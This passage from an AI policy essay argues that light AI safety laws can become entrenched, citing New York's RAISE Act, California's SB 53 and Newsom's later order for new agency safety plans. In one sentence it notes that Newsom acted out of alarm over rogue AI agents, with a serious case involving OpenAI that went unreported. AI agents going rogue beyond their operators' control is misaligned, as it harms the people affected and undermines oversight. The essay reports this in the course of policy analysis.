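A light law can also become entrenched, because legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem and companies may defend the weak rule against a stronger one. New York offers some evidence for this worry. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor signed it only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's lighter law. Some safety advocates said the changes considerably weakened it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

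California has moved the other way. In September 2026, about a year after signing SB 53, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The light law evidently didn't prevent a stronger response. But Newsom acted out of alarm over rogue AI agents, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the most serious case. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, says Newsom was wrong to veto the first and settle for the narrower one.

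Supporters of a light start can reply that having no law also entrenches the status quo, because companies grow and users come to depend on their products. That is a good argument for acting, but some light laws may still be hard to improve. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, predicts that California's early choices about which companies to cover and how to handle incident reports will shape its approach for years. Legislators could reduce the risk of locking in poor choices by requiring at the start what companies will later resist, such as access to their records, and by letting officials revise definitions and thresholds. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions.
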